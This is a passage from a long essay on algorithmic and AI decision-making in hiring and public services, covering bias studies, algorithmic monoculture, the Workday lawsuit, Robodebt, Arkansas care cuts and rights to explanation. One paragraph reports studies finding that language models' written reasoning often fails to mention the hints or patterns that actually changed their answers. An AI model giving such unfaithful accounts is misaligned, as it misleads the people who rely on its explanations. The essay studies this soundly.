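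Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that a model trained on earlier cases could reduce missed court dates by about a quarter without jailing more people, or reduce the number of people jailed by about 40% without increasing missed court dates. These figures depend partly on guesses about what jailed defendants would have done if released, based on similar defendants who were released. They also come from a simulation, so they don't account for how judges would use the model or how defendants would react to it. The study is still strong evidence that judges made avoidable mistakes, because they released many of the defendants whom the model correctly rated as very risky.

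Employers can rarely copy this method, because few assign applications to recruiters at random or track which recruiters are lenient. But they can hire a few doubtful applicants on trial. In *Hiring as Exploration*, the economists Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman used past applications for professional jobs at a large American company to build a CV-screening model based on this idea.

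Li, Raymond and Bergman's model adds a bonus for uncertainty to each applicant's predicted chance of success. For instance, an applicant from a familiar background might have a predicted chance of 0.30, give or take 0.02, while one from a background the company has rarely hired from has 0.27, give or take 0.10. A model without the bonus would rank the first applicant higher. With the bonus, they score 0.32 and 0.37, so the second gets the interview, and the result, good or bad, is used to train the model.

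Both kinds of model chose people who were more likely to get through the company's hiring process than those its recruiters had chosen. The ordinary model selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants, but the model with the bonus increased the diversity of the people selected, so greater accuracy didn't require less diversity. However, the study measured success by whether the company would eventually hire the person, so it can't show that those hired did the job well.

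### How steady are language models?

Little of this evidence concerns language models. The formulas in Kuncel and colleagues' studies weight each fact the same way every time, so the same record always gets the same score. A language model that reads a whole CV and returns a mark out of 10 works more like an expert who forms an overall impression. Nobody has fixed in advance how much weight it gives to four years' experience, and that weight can vary with the surrounding words.

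Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same CV may get a 7 on one run and an 8 on the next. Developers can remove most of that variation by changing a setting. Keeping the score the same when something irrelevant changes is a harder test of consistency.

The order in which a language model sees applicants can affect which one it chooses. In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, David Rozado (2025) gave 22 models pairs of CVs for 70 professions and asked them to choose the better candidate. They chose the first candidate more than 60% of the time. An employer that knows about this bias can deal with it by running every pair in both orders and treating a changed answer as a tie.

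Changing a model's instructions can also make it discriminate. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks, 2025) tested models that treated racial groups and sexes nearly equally when given simple instructions that told them not to discriminate. When the researchers added details a real employer would include, such as a description of the company and a request to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview recommendation rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female applicants. A product could therefore pass its supplier's discrimination tests and still discriminate when an employer adds its own instructions.

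A model's preferences can also depend on who wrote the application. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi Jiang found that language models tend to prefer résumés they wrote to ones written by people, even when the content is of similar quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés. This preference is very consistent, but it is unrelated to how well someone can do the job. The researchers reduced it by more than half with fairly simple measures.

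Studies disagree about which groups the models favour. Rozado's models chose the woman in about 57% of pairs, although each CV carried a male name as often as a female one. Jiafu An and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had several models score about 361,000 invented résumés. Women got higher scores than men with similar qualifications, as in the other two studies, but Black men got lower ones. They estimated that this would change an applicant's chance of being hired by roughly one to three percentage points. The most likely explanation for the disagreement is that results depend on the model and the wording, so an employer can't assume that a finding about one product applies to another, or to a later version of the same one.

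Machines should be compared with human recruiters, who also discriminate. For a study published in 2022, Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 invented applications to large American employers. Applicants with distinctively Black names were about two percentage points less likely to hear back than those with distinctively white names. That gap is similar in size to the gaps An and colleagues found, though the two studies measured different things. In Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, 3.3% of surveyed applicants in the AI group reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0% of those with a human interviewer. These reports may be a poor guide to actual discrimination, since women may not know when a machine has marked them down.

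Overall figures can also hide differences between smaller groups. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes an audit of about 497,000 records from a partly automated public employment service. The overall figures looked equal, but there were gaps by age, by salary, and for people who belonged to more than one group.

An employer that wants the benefits of a formula could use a language model only to extract each applicant's years of experience and qualifications. A fixed formula could then combine these with the score from a skills test. Staff could check the extracted facts against a sample of CVs, which is much easier than checking whether a mark of 7 out of 10 is fair. The order of the applications would no longer affect how the facts are combined, and elegant writing would count for less. The employer would lose whatever else a language model can learn from a CV as a whole,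 which may be useful. But before relying on a model's overall mark, the employer should ask for evidence that it predicts job performance better than the formula does, because people's overall judgements usually don't.

### Time, money and waiting

If a recruiter spends six minutes on each of the sales employer's 1,000 applications, reading them all takes 100 hours. Having four recruiters score each one separately to reduce noise takes 400 hours. Software can read them all in an afternoon. Vendors advertise savings like this, but whether the whole process gets faster depends on whether reading applications was causing the delay.

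In Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, the AI was available at any hour and the median successful applicant got an interview sooner. Recruiters then took longer to review interviews they hadn't conducted. The median time from interview to offer decision was 6.7 days in the AI group and 2.6 days in the human group. The time from first application to first day at work was 22 days with the AI and 19 without, although that difference could be due to chance.

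The financial savings were also modest in this setting. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that a human interview costs $2.48 where wages are low and $6.37 where they are high, while an AI interview costs between $1.30 and $3.03, plus $10,000 to set up the system. Where wages are low and the AI is expensive, human interviews remain cheaper. In the most favourable case, the employer saves $5.07 per interview and recovers the set-up cost after 1,972 interviews, so an employer with 1,000 applicants would need a second round of hiring to recover it. These are rough calculations based on list prices, not the company's accounts.

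Some of the employer's saving comes at the expense of applicants' time. *Better Together* (2025) describes an experiment in which employers advertised four jobs, received 4,323 applications and invited every applicant to an AI interview lasting 30 to 40 minutes. The 1,108 people who completed it spent about 650 hours in total, assuming an average of 35 minutes each. An employer would be unlikely to pay recruiters to interview that many people for four jobs. When interviews cost almost nothing, the employer has little reason to limit them, and most of the people interviewed spend the time without getting a job.

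Applicants' preferences are mixed. When Jabarian and Henkel offered applicants a choice, 78% chose the AI interviewer. But *AI-Enabled Job Markets*, a field experiment with 4,562 jobseekers, found that participation was about a quarter lower when jobseekers learned that AI would do the matching. Convenience may explain part of the difference, because the first group had already applied and could have the interview that night, while the second was still deciding whether to take part.

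Keeping people in charge can harm those who depend on the decision. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq) gives the example of Flint, Michigan, which had a machine learning tool that was very good at predicting which homes had defective water pipes. In 2018, after pressure from residents, the city went back to having people choose where to dig. They found defective pipes far less often, and each wasted dig left another household waiting for a safe pipe.

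Waiting does the most harm when the decision is about basic income or care. In The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, the legal scholar Cary Coglianese points out that some people wait years for officials to decide their cases. Back payments can't undo an eviction that happened in the meantime. If a model could correctly approve the clear cases in a day, it would help those applicants and free officials to deal with the rest. But if an agency automated only the interviews and officials still had to review every file, applicants might reach the first stage sooner and then wait longer at the next, as they did in the Philippines.

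## What happens when one system repeats the same mistake?

A consistent model also repeats its mistakes. If one employer's model marks people down for a gap in their work history, they may miss out on one job, but if most employers in a trade buy the same model, those people may struggle to find any job in it. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture: many organisations rely on the same system and so make the same errors. It is the main objection to replacing inconsistent recruiters with a consistent model.

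### Does a bad rule wrong the people it rejects?

Software usually applies rules consistently, but those rules can easily make no sense. If the few past employees who went to a certain college all happened to do badly, a model may learn to reject every applicant from that college.

In a 2022 article, the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argue that an employer that uses such a model does not wrong the people it rejects merely by being arbitrary. A senseless rule serves the employer's own aims badly, so an applicant who complained about it would be claiming that the employer owes it to her to pursue its own interests efficiently. It is hard to see why it would. An employer can still wrong applicants by discriminating against them or by breaking a promise about its criteria, but then the wrong is the discrimination or the broken promise, not the arbitrariness.

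Creel and Hellman think scale matters because shutting someone out of most jobs or loans does serious harm, which needs a justification. A senseless rule has none. Even a rule that helps employers may not have enough justification to keep a person out of a whole trade. They therefore care more about stopping organisations from all rejecting the same people than about making each rule more sensible.

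*When is automated decision making legitimate?* is stricter about single employers. It argues that choosing staff by coin flip disrespects people with a lot at stake, and that being able to apply elsewhere may do little to excuse it. Both views could be right, since a careless rejection can be disrespectful without doing much damage.

### Ten employers and one model

In the invented sales example, the model wrongly rejected 50 of the 200 qualified applicants, so a qualified applicant had a 0.25 chance of being wrongly rejected. Suppose these qualified applicants apply to ten employers that all make this mistake at the same rate.

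If ten employers each wrongly reject 25% of qualified applicants and err independently, the chance that all ten reject a particular qualified applicant is 0.25¹⁰, or about one in a million. If all ten follow the same model, an applicant rejected by one is rejected by all, so the chance is 0.25. The expected number of wrongful rejections per qualified applicant is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 in both cases.

| For each qualified applicant | Independent employers | One shared model |
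|---|---|---|
| Expected wrongful rejections | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Chance that all ten employers reject them | about 0.000001 | 0.25 |
| Chance that none of the ten rejects them | about 0.06 | 0.75 |

An auditor who measured each employer's error rate would find no difference between the two columns. But most people need only one job, so ten rejections harm one person far more than one rejection harms each of ten people.

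The calculation assumes that all ten employers want the same thing, and that independent recruiters are equally likely to misjudge every qualified applicant. Real recruiters share some opinions, so their results would fall somewhere between the columns. The calculation also assumes that employers never reconsider. Ten employers that accept the same people can't all hire them, so some would have to go back to applicants they had rejected.

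### Can a more accurate tool lead to worse hires?

Monoculture can hurt employers too. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two employers that each hire one person. Each employer can rank the applicants using its own recruiters, who work independently of the other employer's, or using a more accurate algorithm that gives both employers the same ranking. The employers then choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked applicant still available.

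This can go wrong in a hypothetical case with three applicants, one outstanding and two equally poor. Any recruiter ranks the outstanding applicant first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. The algorithm ranks her first 70% of the time, second 15% and last 15%.

If both employers use the algorithm, they hire the top two people on its list. They miss her only when it ranks her last, so the chance that one of them hires her is 85%. If both use recruiters, the employer that chooses first hires her 60% of the time. When it doesn't, the second employer's recruiter judges the two remaining applicants separately and picks her 70% of the time. The chance that one of them hires her is then 88% (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7).

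| | Chance employer A hires her | Chance employer B hires her | Chance that either does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use recruiters | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Only A uses the algorithm | 0.505 | 0.405 | 0.91 |
| Both use the algorithm | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0.85 |

Employer A improves its chances by switching from recruiters to the algorithm, and Employer B then raises its own from 0.405 to 0.425 by switching too. Once both have switched, each is worse off than when both used recruiters, but neither can improve its chances by switching back alone.

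Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that for recruiters of any accuracy, some more accurate algorithm will produce this trap, as long as two conditions hold. An employer choosing second must do better with an independent ranking than with an equally accurate copy of its rival's, and it must benefit from having a less accurate rival. Other more accurate algorithms can still help. One that ranked the outstanding applicant first 80% of the time and last 10% of the time would raise the chance of hiring her to 0.90, which is higher than the recruiters' chance.

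*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on how much welfare a hiring market can lose to monoculture, and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk overall in markets of the kind it models. However, total welfare can stay high even if the same few people lose out every time.

### Do real systems reject the same people?

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) use "outcome homogenisation" to mean the extent to which the same people get bad outcomes from every decision-maker. They measure it by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. A result of 1 means that the systems behave as if they were independent. In the example of ten employers using one model, the result is 0.25/0.25¹⁰, or about 262,000.

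The researchers trained models to make several predictions about the same people, such as whether they had a job and whether they had health insurance. Models trained on the same records generally failed the same individuals more often than models trained on separate samples, although the two groups had nearly identical error rates. Building systems on a shared large model had mixed effects. The failures of image systems built on a shared model overlapped less than those of systems trained from scratch, which surprised the researchers.

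The best evidence from real hiring concerns pymetrics, a company that tests applicants with online games. For each job, it trained a model on the game results of at least 50 people already doing the work. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications that pymetrics screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The models recommended 58% of applicants on average, and employers typically rejected the rest. Among people who applied for four jobs, 10% were recommended for none of them, as were 4% of those who applied for ten. Both figures are higher than they would be if the decisions were independent of each other.

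For comparison, the researchers reanalysed the 83,000 invented applications that Kline, Rose and Walters had sent to large American employers. Rejection by every employer was about as common there as it would be if employers decided independently. This suggests that the shared supplier caused the extra rejections at pymetrics, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because Kline and his colleagues designed their invented applicants to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, and good recruiters working independently would all reject a very weak one. The researchers also didn't measure whether the games predict job performance, so it is unclear how many of the rejections were mistakes.

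When pymetrics ran 939 of the applicants through 495 of its models, every applicant got recommendations from at least 52. In a more realistic simulation, applicants had to apply for 25 jobs before their risk of getting no recommendation fell below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. A recommendation only gets an application in front of a recruiter, so finding a job would take even more applications.

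Combining results from many employers also hid racial gaps. Overall, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White ones, close enough to pass the usual American test for possible discrimination. But when checked individually, about 11% of jobs failed the test for Black applicants, and those jobs received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants.

### Are different language models different enough?

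Employers that buy language models from different companies may get less variety than they expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies developed them.

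The researchers also had 20 models rate real résumés, and simulated 20 employers that each picked one of these models at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it rated highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers had chosen interviewees at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Some of those 20% may have been poor applicants who didn't merit an interview. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

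*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. This measure exaggerates how similar the models are, because it defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would therefore have perfectly correlated errors, even if they had never shared information. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that whether models agree too much depends on the baseline used for comparison, since they may fail together simply because some questions are hard. Kim and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their own measure, since some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others.

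They also found that a shared model can benefit applicants. In a second simulation, each employer had one job and kept making offers until it was filled. When every employer used the same model, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better, because the few applicants it favoured had several offers to choose from. Sending many applications also mattered less, which helps people who have little time to apply. An applicant who sent 30 was about twice as likely to find a job as one who sent one, compared with about seven times as likely when employers chose at random. But the average for job quality excludes applicants who found no work, including anyone the shared model kept out of every job.

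### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black American over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that use hiring software from Workday, and was rejected every time. According to Financial Express's *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’*, one rejection arrived in the middle of the night on a weekend, which made him suspect that no person had read his application. In February 2023 he sued Workday, rather than the employers, in a federal court in California, alleging that its screening tools disadvantage people because of their race, age and disability.

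Workday denies this. In ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, a spokesperson says the company's tools "don't make hiring decisions", that customers keep full control of hiring, and that the technology looks only at job qualifications.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and ruled that Workday was not an employment agency, but she let Mobley continue to argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she gave preliminary permission for the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over could join.

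Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026) reports that on 22 June 2026 the judge largely refused Workday's request to dismiss the amended case. The applicants can pursue claims under California law even if they and the jobs were outside California, because they allege that the screening decisions came from Workday's operations in the state. They can also pursue a claim that the tools disadvantage disabled people through indirect signs such as gaps in employment. The judge dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

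None of these rulings decides whether Workday's software discriminates. The employment lawyers on Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* make this point about the June decision. When a company asks a judge to dismiss a case, the judge considers whether the allegations would support a legal claim if they were true. Nobody has yet proved the allegations against Workday.

A long run of rejections doesn't prove that the tools share an error. If each application had an independent 3% chance of success, about 5% of people who sent 100 would be rejected every time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). To find a shared error, someone would have to compare how the tools treated similar applicants at many employers. An applicant can't do that alone because the records belong to Workday and its customers, but the lawsuit may reveal some of them.

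### Robodebt

An error can spread in the same way without machine learning. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government ran an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments of benefits. By law, people's benefits depended on what they earned each fortnight. The scheme took their annual earnings from tax records and divided them evenly across the year's fortnights. If the result didn't match the income a person had reported, the scheme assumed the person owed money unless they could show otherwise.

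Suppose a woman earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and received benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. The scheme would average her A$13,000 in earnings over the year's 26 fortnights, which gives A$500 a fortnight. It would then treat her as having hidden A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights when she was out of work. If benefits fell by 40 cents for every dollar earned, it would demand 13 × A$200 = A$2,600 that she didn't owe.

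Officials chose this rule, and government lawyers had advised in 2014 that it did not fit the law. Staff had used averaging before, but they checked cases by hand, which limited how many they could pursue. Automation removed most of that checking, and the government then demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people. The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in its 2023 report.

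Robodebt is therefore evidence against the view that it is enough for people to set the rules and machines to apply them. It also shows why monoculture matters more in government. A rejected salesperson can try another employer, but people on benefits have only one agency to deal with, so a mistake in its rule affects everyone the rule covers.

### Finding shared errors and breaking them up

Defenders of machines can reply that human recruiters often share the same prejudices, so their mistakes are correlated too. Suppose each recruiter rejects 70% of qualified applicants with certain accents or surnames, who make up a tenth of the qualified pool, and 20% of the rest. The average rejection rate is still 25%, but the chance that ten such recruiters all reject a qualified applicant rises to about 0.3%. That is about 3,000 times higher than if every qualified applicant were equally likely to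 be rejected, though still far below the 25% for a shared model.

Human prejudice also varies between firms. Bommasani and colleagues cite Kline and his co-authors, who found that 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in decisions about whom to contact. An applicant who meets prejudice at one firm therefore has a fair chance of meeting less at another.

One correction can fix a shared error everywhere a system is used, which isn't possible with thousands of prejudiced recruiters. When Obermeyer and colleagues showed a manufacturer that its healthcare algorithm underestimated the needs of Black patients, the manufacturer could start changing what the algorithm was trained to predict for all its customers.

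An organisation can't correct a shared error until somebody finds it, and the error can look like a series of unrelated cases. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* mentions the British postmasters whom courts convicted of theft or fraud because of flawed software. There were hundreds of convictions over twenty years. An employer sees only its own rejections, so it can't tell that nine others have turned down the same person. Even if someone finds the error, the organisation has to be willing to act. The Australian government could have ended Robodebt's income averaging with one decision at any time, but took years to do so.

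Improving one system may not help the people whom every system fails. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) examined commercial systems for images, speech and text, and found that most improvements to a single system did not significantly reduce the number of cases that every system got wrong.

Creel and Hellman suggest using randomness. Developers can often build several models that are about equally accurate but make mistakes about different people. Suppose a supplier has four models, each of which wrongly rejects a different quarter of the qualified applicants. If it picks a model at random for each application, each employer still wrongly rejects 25% of qualified applicants, but the chance that all ten employers reject a given qualified applicant falls back to about one in a million.

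This works only if the models fail different people, and results from Kim and colleagues suggest that accurate language models often don't. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) studies, mostly in theory, how developers could train a group of models so that they rarely all fail the same person.

Using different models also gives unqualified people more chances. The sales model wrongly accepted 50 of the 800 unqualified applicants, or 6.25%. With ten independent employers, about 48% of unqualified applicants would get at least one offer, compared with 6.25% if all ten shared the model. That may be tolerable in sales, but ten bus companies with independent eyesight tests would hire more drivers who can't see the road properly.

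Randomness also brings back some of the inconsistency that employers buy software to remove, since two identical applicants may get different answers from the same employer. Applicants who can try ten employers may accept this in exchange for a better overall chance of being hired. Randomness would be much harder to defend at a benefits agency, where one of two people with identical earnings could lose their income because of a random draw.

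## Is anyone owed a human decision?

A person rejected by a machine may have a complaint even if the decision was correct. She may object that nobody considered her circumstances, that nobody told her why she was rejected, or that nobody will take responsibility for the result. Weizenbaum objected to computer judges partly for reasons like these, and making the machines more accurate would not resolve that part of his objection.

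### Being judged as an individual

In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns (2022) argues that only human judgement can provide what he calls individual justice, which requires assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it with earlier cases or generalising from them. A model can't do this, because it has learned only how earlier cases turned out. When the small hiring model adds 0.5 for each year of sales experience, it treats this applicant's four years exactly as it would treat anyone else's. In *The Death of the Legal Subject*, Geddes (2022) similarly argues that using predictive algorithms in courts is incompatible with the law's commitment to individualised justice, because their authority comes from patterns in a whole population.

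The legal scholar Frederick Schauer gave the best-known reply in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), which argues that people generalise too and could hardly make judgements otherwise. Suppose a bus company stops retiring all its drivers at 70 and tests each driver's eyesight instead. This seemingly individual test still relies on the generalisation that people who misread the chart drive less safely, though some of them have never had an accident. A manager who talks to an applicant for an hour and finds him evasive is also generalising from other evasive people she has known.

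Schauer's reply rebuts the claim that human judges don't generalise, but it is weaker against the claim that people can notice when a generalisation doesn't fit. For example, anyone who knew that Meehl's cinema-goer had broken his leg would see that he was unlikely to go. An ordinary model can use only the inputs its developer chose, so it would not take the broken leg into account. A language model that reads a whole file might, but the models tested so far tended to apply the rule even when they had identified the unusual fact.

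Involving a person in a decision may do little to guarantee individual consideration, as Arkansas shows. For decades, nurses there used their professional judgement to decide how many hours of home care disabled and elderly people on a public programme would get. In 2016 the state replaced this with an algorithm that works like a long flowchart. It uses about 60 items from an assessor's interview to sort people into categories that determine their hours. *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (Lecher, 2018) describes Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair. The algorithm cut her care from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved.

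In this system, an assessor recorded that an amputee had no foot problems. To treat the amputee as an individual, the assessor would have needed the power to override the system's result.

The nurses used to have that power. The state said this had led to favouritism and arbitrary decisions, but people on the programme replied that there was no evidence of it. When their lawyers suggested letting nurses decide again, federal officials refused. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, an official wrote that the government "would not approve a subjective methodology such as professional discretion". Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at Legal Aid of Arkansas, said the new system gave the same people wildly different scores at different assessments, although their condition hadn't changed. Brant Fries, who developed the tool, said studies suggest this rarely happens.

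Binns recognises that individual justice can conflict with consistency, and that it may be unfair if only some people get the benefit of human judgement. A nurse who gives extra hours to a family that argues its case well may leave fewer for a family that doesn't.

Evidence about the individual matters most when an organisation punishes somebody for something in the past. Suppose the sales employer knows that nine of the ten salespeople at one branch have invented orders, but not which nine. Each is 90% likely to be guilty. Most people would think it wrong to dismiss one of the ten on that basis alone, even though an employer might rely on a 90% chance when predicting who will stay for two years.

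The legal scholar Aziz Huq, drawing on work by the philosopher David Enoch and others, gives one explanation. The 90% figure would be the same whether or not a salesperson had invented orders. If the employer dismisses people because of their branch, staying honest won't protect them, so the threat of dismissal stops deterring anyone. The salesperson's own order records are better evidence because they would have looked different if she had been honest.

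Deterrence probably isn't the whole explanation, since an honest salesperson dismissed because of her branch would have a complaint even if nobody else ever heard about it. Either way, the argument is for judging her on evidence about her own work, which software can gather by checking her orders. A human manager who dismissed her because of her branch would be making the same mistake as a machine that did so.

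### Reasons and a hearing

In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations to look after their own interests within an institution, which she calls informed self-advocacy. Before a decision, they need to know the rules so that they can plan. Afterwards, they need to know how it was made so that they can spot mistakes and hold someone accountable. Her argument concerns hierarchical institutions that people can't easily avoid, so it applies more clearly to a benefits agency than to one of many employers a salesperson might apply to.

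People in Arkansas lacked this kind of explanation. According to De Liban, the nurses who did the assessments told them, "It's not me; it's the computer." A federal judge ruled that the state hadn't told a 90-year-old woman enough in its notice about why it was cutting her hours, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. At one point before the ruling, 196 people had appealed and only nine had won, mostly on procedural grounds.

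The most serious mistakes emerged in court. De Liban asked Fries to work out by hand which category Ethel Jacobs, one of the plaintiffs, belonged in. After a break, the state's lawyer admitted that the system had been using the wrong calculation. A software supplier had installed a version of the algorithm that did not account for diabetes, which disadvantaged about 19% of the people on the programme, according to a report Fries later wrote. Fries told Lecher that this was not an error and that the choice between the two versions was very marginal. New York also used the version without diabetes. The supplier had also coded cerebral palsy wrongly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong hours.

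Fries agreed that most people couldn't easily understand the algorithm but didn't think this was a problem. "My washing machine isn't simple," he told Lecher. But the owner of a washing machine can see whether the clothes come out clean. Dobbs knew she had fewer hours but couldn't tell whether the system had made a mistake or was working as its designers intended.

She needed an explanation, but it didn't have to come from a human decision-maker. After the ruling, the state started sending people lists of the answers that had changed since their last assessment, which a computer can print. But the list only helps if people get it in time. The state later moved to a different system, which found 30% of the people on the programme ineligible for any care. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, by the campaign group TechTonic Justice, says that many of them lost their care at once, before they could appeal.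 Someone who needs help getting out of bed can't easily go without care for several months while waiting for a hearing.

A list of changed answers also doesn't show that the rule is good. Binns (2018), in *Algorithmic accountability and public reason*, argues that organisations owe people a justification for what their systems produce, and that it should meet the standard of public reason. In political philosophy, this roughly means appealing to principles that people with different values could all accept. The state can tell Dobbs that she scored three instead of four for mobility, but to justify the cut, it would also have to say why that difference should reduce her care by so many hours.

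### Can a language model give real reasons?

A language model can easily write each rejected applicant a polite, detailed letter explaining why she didn't get the job. If the explanations were true, such letters would be more informative than the standard rejections most employers send.

There is evidence that a language model's explanation of its answer may leave out what influenced it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A. On a new question, the models often chose A even when it was wrong, and gave plausible explanations that didn't mention the pattern. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic put hints into questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%.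 Developers have since replaced these models, and newer ones may give more accurate accounts of what influenced them.

People also give reasons that had nothing to do with their decisions, so a machine's inaccurate account of how it works doesn't automatically disqualify it. It's more useful to ask what giving a reason commits the decision-maker to. Schauer pointed out in *Giving Reasons* (1995) that a reason is normally more general than the decision it supports. A manager who says she rejected an applicant because of a two-year gap in his work history has committed herself to counting such gaps against other applicants too, unless she can point to a difference between them.

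An employer can test a model's reasons in the same way. If the letter gives the gap as the reason, the employer can remove the gap from the application and rerun the model, preferably several times. It can also check how the model scored other applicants with similar gaps. If removing the gap makes no difference, or if those other applicants did well, the letter only appears to give a reason. A model that passed such tests would meet much of Vredenburgh's demand, as long as the applicant could answer its reasons and change the result.

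The reason a system gives can also influence how people judge a case. In *The Decision No One Authored*, a preprint not yet peer-reviewed, Walton (2026) argues that a person may be free to overrule a system and still adopt its way of looking at the case. For example, if a model writes that an applicant "lacks resilience", the manager might point to evidence that the applicant is resilient without asking whether the job needs resilience. Walton thinks fluent explanations make this more likely, which is plausible, but he offers no experimental evidence.

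The philosopher John Tasioulas would object to a machine judge even if it passed the tests. In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022), he argues that a correct result isn't the only thing that matters in a criminal trial. A human judge can take responsibility for a sentence and answer for it. There is also a kind of reciprocity between judge and defendant, because both are human beings living under the same law. A machine can't go to prison or know what it would be like to lose years of a short life, so it couldn't have that relationship with the defendant even if it explained its sentence perfectly.

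This argument is convincing for criminal trials, where a community condemns one of its own members, but less so for hiring. A recruiter who spends a few seconds on a CV has little relationship with the applicant, and few applicants can hold the recruiter accountable. If reciprocity required a human decision in hiring, it would also seem to require a much better one than most applicants get now.

### What it takes to contest a decision

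Even a truthful explanation may not help someone overturn a wrong decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes contestability from what computer scientists call recourse. Recourse means telling people what to change about their circumstances, for example by paying off a loan before they apply again, on the assumption that the decision was correct. Contestability is for people who think the decision is wrong and want evidence that would overturn it.

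Common explanation methods provide little such evidence. One of them, LIME, makes many small changes to a person's details and records how the model's prediction changes, to estimate which details raise or lower the prediction for people like her. Suppose it shows that more experience lowers the score among applicants similar to one the sales employer rejected. This is suspicious, but Freiesleben and colleagues prove that even if her suspicion is justified, it only establishes that the model is inaccurate somewhere near her case. Nearly every model makes some mistakes, and the prediction for her may still be correct.

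They identify three kinds of evidence that could justify changing the decision. The simplest is evidence that the organisation has a fact wrong. In the small hiring model, an applicant with four years' experience and a pass in the skills test has a 0.73 chance of reaching the quota. If the employer's records say she has only one year, her sum is −2 + 0.5 + 1 = −0.5, and her chance falls to about 0.38. With a threshold of 0.5, correcting the record gets her the job. To find this out, she needs to see the information the employer holds about her and run the model with the correct figures.

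The organisation may also have left out a fact that matters. For example, if software flags a student's essay as cheating, the student might produce handwritten notes and dated drafts. The software's conclusion may have been reasonable given the essay alone, but the drafts show that the student didn't cheat.

The third kind of evidence is that equally good models disagree about the applicant. Suppose the developer trains 100 models that differ only in arbitrary details, such as the random starting point, and 70 would reject her while 30 would accept her. Either 70 or 30 of the models are wrong, depending on which decision the information about her justifies, so a model picked at random from the 100 has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her.

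Her rejection depended partly on which model the employer happened to use, so the employer can no longer claim that the data settled her case. That is a good reason to look at her application again. The disagreement between models doesn't mean there is at least a 30% chance that her rejection was a mistake, because if rejecting her was right, the 30 models that would accept her are wrong.

Freiesleben and colleagues hold organisations to their own standards and deliberately leave aside challenges to those standards. Someone who thinks that sales figures are a bad measure of a salesperson, or that the threshold is too high, would need to make a different kind of argument to whoever set the rule, because no evidence about her own case could show that the rule was wrong.

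### Who is responsible?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a responsibility gap. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because the machine does what they designed it or told it to do. But if a machine changes its own behaviour as it learns, the maker can't foresee what it will do and the operator can't fully control it. Matthias thought it would be unfair to blame either of them for the result, and it makes no sense to blame the machine.

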